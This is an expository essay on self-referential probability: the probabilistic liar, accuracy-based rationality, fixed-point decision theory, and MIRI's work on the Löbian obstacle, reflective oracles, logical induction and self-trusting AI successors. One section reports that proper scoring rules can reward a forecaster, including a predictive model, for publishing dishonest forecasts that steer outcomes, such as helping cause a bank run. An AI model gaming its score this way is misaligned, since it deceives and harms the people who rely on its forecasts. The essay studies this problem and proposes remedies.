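None of this is a contradiction, and Caie can answer some of it. He can stipulate that credences lie between 0 and 1, though he can't then claim that accuracy explains why they do. Introspection fails because δ and "the probability of δ is at most 1/2" are required to have the same credence. If the Brier score counts them as two sentences, the best credences are 1/2 and 1, and introspection holds. Equivalent sentences then have different credences, but his criterion already requires that for π. His case is still weaker in one respect. His other reason for accepting incoherence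 was that introspection conflicts with probabilism, but giving up probabilism doesn't secure introspection unless one also lets equivalent sentences have different credences.

The dependence on the measure is harder to accept. Defenders of the usual argument have a related problem, because different measures can pick out different dominating credences, but the agent should be coherent on all of their measures. Caie has to defend one measure or accept that what is rational varies with the measure. Still, someone who has already accepted credences that add up to 3/2 may accept this too. The reply makes his view much less attractive, but refuting it would require showing that he is asking the wrong question about accuracy.

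### Fitting the world or changing it

Hilary Greaves's 2013 work on epistemic decision theory, which treats credences somewhat like choices, includes a case in which Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague predicts her beliefs well, and the more confident he expects her to be that he is guilty, the more likely he is to have scrambled the contents of some files she has since read. If Charlie believed him innocent, she would be wrong about that but probably right about what was in the files. With enough files, her credences as a whole would be more accurate. Yet it still seems plainly irrational for her to believe him innocent.

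Caie could reply that Charlie's belief is only evidence about the files and does not affect them, whereas a credence in π settles whether π is true. But the case casts doubt on the idea that the rational credences are whichever ones would be most accurate if one had them. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein, and separately Jennifer Carr, distinguish the accuracy of the *act* of adopting some credences from the accuracy of those credences as judged from the agent's current point of view. Konek and Levinstein argue that credences are valuable for fitting the world, and that an agent gets no credit for changing the world to fit them.

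Campbell-Moore agrees and compares two ways of judging from the present point of view. Suppose an agent's credences in π and not-π are 1/3 and 2/3. One way is to weigh the possible worlds by these credences and find which credences have the lowest expected inaccuracy. These are the ones she already has, because under the Brier score every coherent agent expects her own credences to be the most accurate. This restores probabilism but permits too much. Campbell-Moore's example is Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails and that her own credence in heads is 1. Her credences pass because they are coherent, even though her credence in heads is actually 0.

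Campbell-Moore therefore prefers to measure inaccuracy in the world that the agent knows she is in. An introspective agent with credence 1/3 in π knows that π is true, so the most accurate credences are 1 in π and 0 in its negation. If she adopts them, π becomes false and the most accurate credences become 0 and 1, and so on, as in the revision theory. Whatever single credence she has in π, she will judge another to be more accurate. Campbell-Moore hopes that an agent with a range or set of credences can judge her own to be the most accurate, but parts of that account are unfinished. As it stands, her criterion explains what is wrong with each credence in π but doesn't recommend one. Caie's criterion does recommend one, and his complaint about impossible obligations applies to her criterion if it is meant as a requirement.

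Her cleaner answer to the Dutch book is that the agent should not bet at her credences in these cases. If the agent's credence in π is 0, she knows that π is true, so she should pay anything up to £1 for a bet that returns £1 if it is, and she loses nothing by doing so. The drawback is that credence can no longer be defined by betting behaviour, since this agent would stake nearly £1 on a sentence in which she has no confidence.

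### Anti-experts and suspended judgment

Egan and Elga's advice to Alice, not to believe that she is an anti-expert, rests on a general result. An agent is an anti-expert about a claim A if A is true exactly when her credence in A is below 1/2. Suppose she is coherent and introspective, so she is certain what her credences are, and let x be her credence in A. If x is at least 1/2, her credence that she is an anti-expert about A equals her credence in not-A, which is 1 − x. If x is below 1/2, it equals her credence in A, which is x. In both cases, her credence that she is an anti-expert about A is at most 1/2.

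Wedgwood, in *Epistemic Teleology*, accepts that if a perfectly reliable teacher tells you that you are an anti-expert, your only rational option is to doubt the teacher. He also accepts that you may learn today that you will be an anti-expert tomorrow, but must drop that belief tomorrow, even without any evidence against it. This response is awkward for Alice, who might have excellent evidence about her boss, and it doesn't help with π, where the link between credence and truth is a theorem.

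Wedgwood denies that anyone can have an attitude to a proposition like π. He holds that for every proposition a person can consider, some attitude to it is perfectly rational. No attitude to π would be perfectly rational, so nobody can consider π, and the sentence doesn't express that proposition. This position is consistent, but its premise assumes what Caie and Campbell-Moore are arguing about. It also helps little with theories that assign credences to sentences, since the sentence π certainly exists.

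Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment on the probabilistic liar. Suspending judgment is harder to describe for an agent with degrees of belief than for one who can only believe, disbelieve or do neither. Bowen represents it by a set of credences, which means that the agent definitely lacks certain comparative beliefs, not that she is wavering between exact credences. For some pairs of claims, she regards neither as at least as likely as the other. This weakens probabilism in a principled way, because the same attitude has uses unrelated to self-reference.

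However, new sentences can refer to the new attitude. One such sentence is equivalent to "my set of credences in this sentence contains nothing as high as 1/2". If the agent suspends judgment with a set that includes high and low values, the sentence is false, and she can see this. But if she therefore settles on 0, it becomes true. Bowen accepts that such "revenge" problems arise and answers that it should be *indeterminate* which attitude the agent has to these sentences. That allows a further sentence about indeterminate attitudes, which needs a further level of indeterminacy, and so on. No single attitude therefore resolves all of these problems, although each one gets an answer.

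### Beliefs that make themselves true

The handstand has the opposite problem, because more than one credence would be correct. In Greaves's version, Bob must leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Bowen sets out three possible answers. If credences should match chances, any credence is rational. If Bob wants to be as accurate as possible, only 0 and 1 are rational, because at credence x his expected Brier inaccuracy for success is x(1 − x), which is 0 only at those two values. Or perhaps only 1 is rational, since it guarantees that he gets across. Wedgwood thinks that every credence is equally rational here and that the appeal of 0 and 1 is practical.

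One proposal lets practical reasons decide, but only among credences that would be correct if adopted. AlexMennen (2018), in *When wishful thinking works*, credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant and gives the example of a placebo that works on people who know it is a placebo, provided they believe it will work. A patient given this placebo may as well believe it will work. In 2023 Abram Demski developed the idea under the name FixDT, for fixed-point decision theory. FixDT represents the agent's view of her situation as a function *b*, which takes any credences she might adopt and returns the ones that would be correct if she adopted them. She must choose a fixed point, which is a set of credences *p* with *b*(*p*) = *p*. If there are several, she chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

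For Bob, b(x) = x, so every credence is a fixed point and he should choose 1. In Greaves's version of Alice's promotion, the chance of promotion is one minus Alice's credence in it, so b(x) = 1 − x and the only fixed point is 1/2. L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous function of this kind has at least one fixed point. But the function for π is not continuous. It returns 1 for every credence below 1/2 and 0 for every other credence, so it has no fixed point.

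FixDT avoids this by requiring *b* to be continuous. The agent can replace the jump with a steep slope, say from 1 at a credence of 0.49 down to 0 at 0.51, which passes through 1/2 at 1/2. Alternatively, she can let *b* return every value from 0 to 1 at the jump, and Shizuo Kakutani's generalisation of Brouwer's theorem then provides a fixed point. Demski defends continuity as a limit on self-knowledge, since an agent may be unable to tell whether her credence is exactly 1/2 or slightly below. That is plausible, but 1/2 is a fixed point of the smoothed function, not the original one, and a credence of exactly 1/2 still makes π false.

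Demski also hoped to do without a separate notion of action. If a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot is confident enough that it will turn on, then the robot chooses what to do by choosing what to believe. But the robot may not learn which fixed points exist. Suppose there is a good one and a bad one, and the robot gives weight to a false hypothesis that pulls its credences towards the bad one. Its credences may then settle at the bad fixed point, where the false hypothesis and the true one make the same prediction, so the robot never sees evidence of its error. A robot can learn fixed points that attract nearby credences but not those that repel them, and the attracting ones may be terrible.

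### Forecasts that affect outcomes

The same questions arise for forecasters whose announcements people act on. Under a "strictly proper" scoring rule, such as the Brier score, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting her real credences. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that when forecasts do affect outcomes, such rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

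Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run. If it announces a probability p, the real probability becomes p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The honest forecasts are the fixed points 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.1 and 0.9 the expected Brier inaccuracy is 0.09. But if the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the real probability becomes 0.946 and the expected inaccuracy is only 0.054, the lowest possible. A newspaper that wants the best expected score will therefore publish a wrong forecast that helps to ruin the bank, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict.

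This problem extends beyond the example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper rule, a dishonest forecast sometimes scores best even when exactly one honest forecast exists. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, setting aside forecasts that give some outcome probability 0 or 1. For questions with two possible answers, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. With more than two answers, no rule can guarantee this.

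Caie's criterion, like the forecaster's incentive here, scores credences in the world those credences produce. Campbell-Moore's preferred alternative corresponds to what this literature calls performative stability, which requires a forecast to score best against the outcomes it has already brought about. Oesterheld and colleagues show that stable forecasts are always fixed points, and that repeated retraining and prediction markets lead to fixed points or close to them. These results are a practical argument for her view, at least where fixed points exist.

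Where no correct forecast exists, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, recommend making a conditional forecast instead. In their example, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above 1/2, and there will be many cases if and only if it does not impose distancing. No unconditional forecast is correct, for the same reason as with π. But the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and leave the decision to the government. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which variables influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast is conditional on something that screens off its own influence. Even then, ordinary scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts,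 so Boeken and colleagues propose scoring an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about.

The agent's credence directly determines whether π is true, without a government acting in between. A forecast can therefore be conditional only on that credence, and the correct one is that π is true if her credence is below 1/2 and false otherwise, which she already knew.

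## What did MIRI's reflection theorem achieve, and what came of it?

Researchers at MIRI came to the probabilistic liar by asking how a machine that builds other machines could have good grounds to trust a successor that reasons as well as it does.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an AI system acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal, and one available action is to switch on a successor that follows the same rule. The system can't check all of the successor's future actions beforehand, so it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system T, then T has to prove that everything provable in T is true.

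Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out. In the terms of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a system T trusts itself about a sentence φ if it proves "if T proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only when it already proves φ. The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's result that no consistent system with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency.

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
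2. Add not-φ to T. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove φ.
3. That amounts to proving that T plus not-φ is consistent. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent.
4. If adding not-φ to T yields a contradiction, T proves φ.

If a theory T could prove, for every sentence including "0 = 1", that the sentence is true if T proves it, then T would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system can prove that weaker systems are sound but cannot, in general, do the same for equally strong ones. In his 2013 announcement of the theorem, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky describes the consequence as a staircase in which each successor has a mathematically weaker proof system than the one before. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, applies equally to a machine that rewrites its own code. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems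 that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the second agent think but not act, which avoids the problem but gives up most of the reason for having a successor.

### Self-knowledge up to any margin

Tarski had shown that a system cannot define its own truth, so Christiano proposed letting it describe its own probabilities. He worked the idea out with Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Yudkowsky recalls that the four spent a week-long workshop proving that one version of the idea after another could not work, and found the one in the draft the day after the workshop was due to end.

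They start with a consistent theory T that has enough arithmetic and no symbol for probability, and add a symbol P to its language. The theorem states that some probability function P, defined on every sentence of the enlarged language, gives T probability 1 and satisfies Christiano's reflection schema. For every sentence φ and all rationals a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

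P denotes the function when it appears outside the quotation marks and the language's symbol for that function when it appears inside them. The first draft stated the theorem only for sentences without the symbol, which a reader pointed out was trivial. The proof covered all sentences, so only the statement had to be corrected.

Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3". If P(G) were 0.2, the schema would give "P(G) < 0.3" probability 1, so G would have probability 1 too. If P(G) were 0.4, the schema would give "P(G) > 0.3" probability 1, so G would have probability 0. That leaves only 0.3. If the schema also covered closed intervals, it would give probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.3 and 0.3, so G would have probability 0 and no value would be possible. With open intervals, there is probability 1 that P(G) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and so on, but "P(G) is at least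 0.3" never has to have probability 1. Since G is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3", that statement has probability 0.3 too. Yudkowsky describes the other 0.7 as credence that the value is a tiny bit higher than 0.3, though the schema would also allow it to be credence that the value is exactly 0.3.

### The proof

The proof looks for a fixed point among all the candidate probability functions.

1. Let A be the set of probability functions on the enlarged language that give T probability 1. Each is a point in an infinite-dimensional cube, with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each sentence. A is not empty, because T is consistent. It is convex, since the average of two such functions is another. It is also compact, meaning roughly that no sequence in A can run off without some part of it closing in on a member of A.
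2. For each P in A, collect every statement "a < P(φ) < b" that is true of P. Let f(P) be the set of functions in A that are certain of all of them. This set is never empty: take a model of T and let the symbol stand for the function P itself. It is also convex and compact.
3. Suppose P₁, P₂, P₃... approach P, each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ), and the Qₙ approach Q. Then Q belongs to f(P). For if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) from some point on. From there every Qₙ is certain of the corresponding statement, and therefore Q is too.
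4. Kakutani's theorem, in its infinite-dimensional form, states that under these conditions some P belongs to f(P). This P is certain of every interval statement that is true of it, as the schema requires.

Open intervals matter in step 3. With closed intervals, P(φ) could be exactly 0.3 while every Pₙ(φ) was slightly less, and the Qₙ would not have to assign probability 1 to the statement "P(φ) ≥ 0.3". Kakutani's theorem is also used to prove that games have equilibria, and FixDT relies on it to deal with jumps.

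### Infinitesimal doubts

P assigns probability 1 to P(G) being above 0.29, above 0.299, above 0.2999 and so on, but probability 0.3 to P(G) being below 0.3. No real number is below 0.3 and above all of those bounds, so in the models where G is true, the symbol P(G) has a nonstandard value, infinitesimally less than 0.3. A first-order theory cannot exclude such models.

The drawback is that countable additivity fails for statements about numbers, much as McGee's sentence made it troublesome for RKσ. "P(G) < 0.3" is equivalent to "for some n, P(G) is below 0.3 − 1/n". Each instance of the second statement has probability 0, but the statement itself has probability 0.3.

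P also satisfies the schema without giving probability 1 to every instance of it. One example is "if 0 < P(G) < 0.3, then P gives probability 1 to '0 < P(G) < 0.3'". P gives the antecedent probability 0.3. It gives the consequent probability 0, because it gives probability 1 to the claim that the antecedent's probability is within a small margin of 0.3. The whole instance therefore has probability only 0.7. The theorem is consistent with the proof by Cieśliński and colleagues that introspection fails as an axiom, because their proof requires an agent who is certain of the principle. The lack of that certainty is a shortcoming for an agent who wants to endorse her own way of reasoning.

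The theorem drew attention from mathematicians, including John Baez, and Christiano presented it at Harvard that October, in a talk recorded in MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013). Philosophers have used it less. Campbell-Moore cites the draft but repairs introspection differently, by applying it only to statements that are true according to a truth predicate. Christiano's P obeys the finite laws of probability, gives G an exact probability and is accurate about its own value for every sentence to within any margin. Campbell-Moore gives up all three for sentences like G, in return for exact introspection elsewhere and a form of countable additivity. Neither repair is better in every respect, but Christiano's is more useful for a designer who needs one number for each sentence.

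### Five dollars, and a button

The theorem shows that a suitable P exists but doesn't give a way to compute one. No program could do so, because P must give probability 1 to everything T proves. There are also many suitable functions P. A handstand sentence is true exactly when its own probability is at least 1/2, and the schema allows that probability to be 0, 1/2 or 1.

Some of these functions support bad decisions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement describes an agent who can take a sure 5 or a gamble that pays 10 unless a sentence H is true, where H is equivalent to "P(H) < 0.1". The schema gives H probability 0.1, so the gamble should be worth 9. But if the agent is certain that she will take the 5, the probability that she gambles is 0, and the schema only requires her to be certain that this probability is smaller than every positive rational. It may still be a positive infinitesimal,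 and the schema does not control how that infinitesimal divides between H and not-H. If more than half goes to H, the gamble looks worth less than 5 on the supposition that she takes it, so she takes the 5, which makes her certainty correct. This is a form of the five-and-ten problem, where an agent settles for less because of baseless beliefs about what would happen if she chose otherwise. Another commenter, who had met similar failures, concluded that the schema is too weak to prevent them.

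The procrastination paradox is more damaging, because it suggests that full trust in one's equals would be a mistake even if it were possible. An endless line of agents must ensure that one of them eventually presses a button. Each agent leaves it alone if she can prove that a later agent will press it. The first agent reasons that the second will either press it or have a proof that a later agent will. If she trusts the second agent's proofs, she concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so she leaves it alone. Every later agent reasons the same way about the next, so nobody presses it.

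Christiano's schema leads to the same result if each agent presses exactly when P assigns a probability below 0.99 to the claim that a later agent will press.

1. Suppose P gives less than 0.99 to "someone after agent 5 presses".
2. "Someone after agent 6 presses" implies that claim, so its probability is below 0.99 as well.
3. By the schema, P is certain that this probability is below 0.99, and so certain that agent 6 presses.
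4. P then gives probability 1 to "someone after agent 5 presses", which contradicts step 1.

The same argument works for every agent in the line, so nobody presses the button, even though *every* P that satisfies the schema assigns a probability of at least 99% to somebody pressing it later. P avoids contradiction because it assigns most of its probability to a press at a nonstandard time, later than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. A deadline would remove the paradox, because the last agent couldn't leave the button to anyone else.

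### Oracles that answer at random

Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014) modelled a different construction on Christiano's schema and the mixed strategies of game theory. In a comment on it, Christiano suggested a version for computer scientists that he and Jessica Taylor had worked out the previous year. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) developed the approach. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

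Suppose a machine asks a reflective oracle whether the machine itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that every reflective oracle must answer this machine with a fair coin flip. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle's answer is not false. No infinitesimals are necessary, because a machine's behaviour, unlike the truth of G, can be random.

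Wyeth and colleagues apply the oracles to a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. To learn to predict one another, players need beliefs that give some probability to what the others actually do. If the others are also reasoning optimally from such beliefs, it is hard to find a class of strategies that contains everyone's strategy. With a reflective oracle, one class contains all computable strategies and the best responses to beliefs about the class. Some of these oracles are also closer to being computable than Christiano's P seemed in 2013. They are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's probabilities, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

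Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, applies reflective oracles to a predictor that mixes all hypotheses in a class and gives shorter ones more weight. The ordinary predictor lies outside the class of computable hypotheses it mixes, but the reflective one belongs to its own class. Kusum asks whether the reflective predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence, for example that every even bit repeats the bit before, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. The ordinary predictor can fail at this unless its probabilities are normalised. For the reflective predictor, Kusum constructs a rival hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd ones. Because the rival is in the class, the predictor can't do much worse than it in the long run, and so must learn the rule. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*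 (2025) proves that a similar self-consistent predictor exists for agents that are part of the world they predict.

The button problem also arises with oracles. Suppose a machine searches the line for a later agent who presses. If there isn't one, the machine never halts, and the definition allows an oracle to give any answer about a machine that never halts. The oracle may therefore answer that somebody later will press. If every agent relies on that answer, nobody presses, the search never halts, and the oracle's answer still satisfies the definition. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours agents built on reflective oracles but describes a different serious limitation: their computing power is unbounded, so it is unclear how they would respond to a chance to improve themselves.

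### Prices that learn about themselves

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced logical induction in 2016. It gives up certainty about the theorems of T in order to be computable, though it is too slow to be practical. Each day, a logical inductor sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence, which serves as its credence in that sentence. No trader with an efficient strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices.

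The shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), includes a theorem on self-knowledge. If today's price for a sentence lies inside an interval by more than a small margin, the inductor assigns probability near 1 to the statement that the price is in the interval, and near 0 if the price lies outside by more than that margin. The margin and the error both shrink towards zero as the days pass. The theorem resembles Christiano's schema, with shrinking errors in place of infinitesimal ones.

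For the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 0.5", the price converges to 0.5. If it were 0.4 on infinitely many days, the sentence would be true on those days, and a trader could keep buying at 0.4 and collecting 1. At 0.6 a trader could profit by selling. Neither strategy works near 0.5, because traders' orders must vary continuously with the price, so they cannot switch from buying to selling exactly at the threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to asking a person how likely it is that, at 10am tomorrow, she will assign this same claim a probability below 80%. She might well hover around 80%, unsure which side she will land on. They also proved a smoothed form of van Fraassen's Reflection for the inductor's own later prices, which is closer to the trust MIRI had wanted.

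### Trust without Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem fails if one replaces "T proves" with "has probability above 0.9". Its proof has to infer y from x and "if x then y", but credences of 0.91 in each of those guarantee only 0.82 for y, which is below the threshold. Abram Demski notes in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* that this removes the Löbian obstacle but also loses the results that used Löb's theorem to show that programs could cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma by reading one another's code.

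Demski's substitute is a probabilistic version of James Payor's lemma. In this version, Bx means "x has probability above the threshold". If a system proves that B(if Bx then x) implies x, it proves x.

1. x implies "if Bx then x". A sentence is never more probable than what provably follows from it, so Bx implies B(if Bx then x).
2. By assumption, that implies x. The system has now proved "if Bx then x".
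3. Whatever the system proves has probability 1, so it also proves B(if Bx then x), and by the assumption it proves x.

Let x be "everyone cooperates". Suppose each agent cooperates if it is confident enough that shared confidence in x would make x true. Then all the agents will cooperate.

Demski was unsure whether this proof's two probability rules are consistent when sentences can refer to their own probabilities. Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, argued that Christiano's theorem settles the question. Demski objected that Kumar had treated probability 1 as provability. Under the schema, a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has probability below 1" gets probability 1, although it is false and has no proof. Kumar later called the post's framing "somewhat confused", and a reference page on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still qualifies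 the idea with "if it works out".

The philosophers' work answers the consistency question. RKf, the consistent axiom system of Cieśliński and colleagues, includes one of Demski's rules, necessitation. The other rule follows, because if RKf proves that x implies y, then "not-x or y" has probability 1, and the sum rule gives P(x) ≤ P(y). But RKf constrains credences too weakly to give a reason to expect real agents to have the beliefs that the lemma needs.

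In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) set aside proof systems and ask when an agent who maximises expected utility would have no wish to modify herself. They say that her properties then "tile", meaning they repeat over time like tiles on a floor. Their agents are updateless, meaning they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. If such an agent picks her whole policy at once, and only her outward behaviour affects how well she does, it is easy to show that she never strictly prefers to modify herself, because any self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves identically without self-modification.

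Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent who decides everything at once never has to trust a later decision. Their first theorem for an agent who decides case by case assumes that her separate choices never work against one another. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming the trust that the theorem was meant to explain. They then look for assumptions that make the agent reason about her later decisions. An undated follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces the agent's unlimited logical knowledge with a logical inductor's estimates. It derives that the apparent advantage of self-modification shrinks to zero on average, given further conditions on how choices in different situations are related.

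Recent papers still discuss the older obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the usual axioms for knowledge and belief to avoid it, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the formal limits on self-improving AI, crediting Christiano's approach with "partial circumvention". Demski has moved on to studying trust between different reasoners. *Abram Demski*, a MATS page for prospective research fellows, describes a project on when a logical inductor representing human science and philosophy should trust another representing progress in AI.
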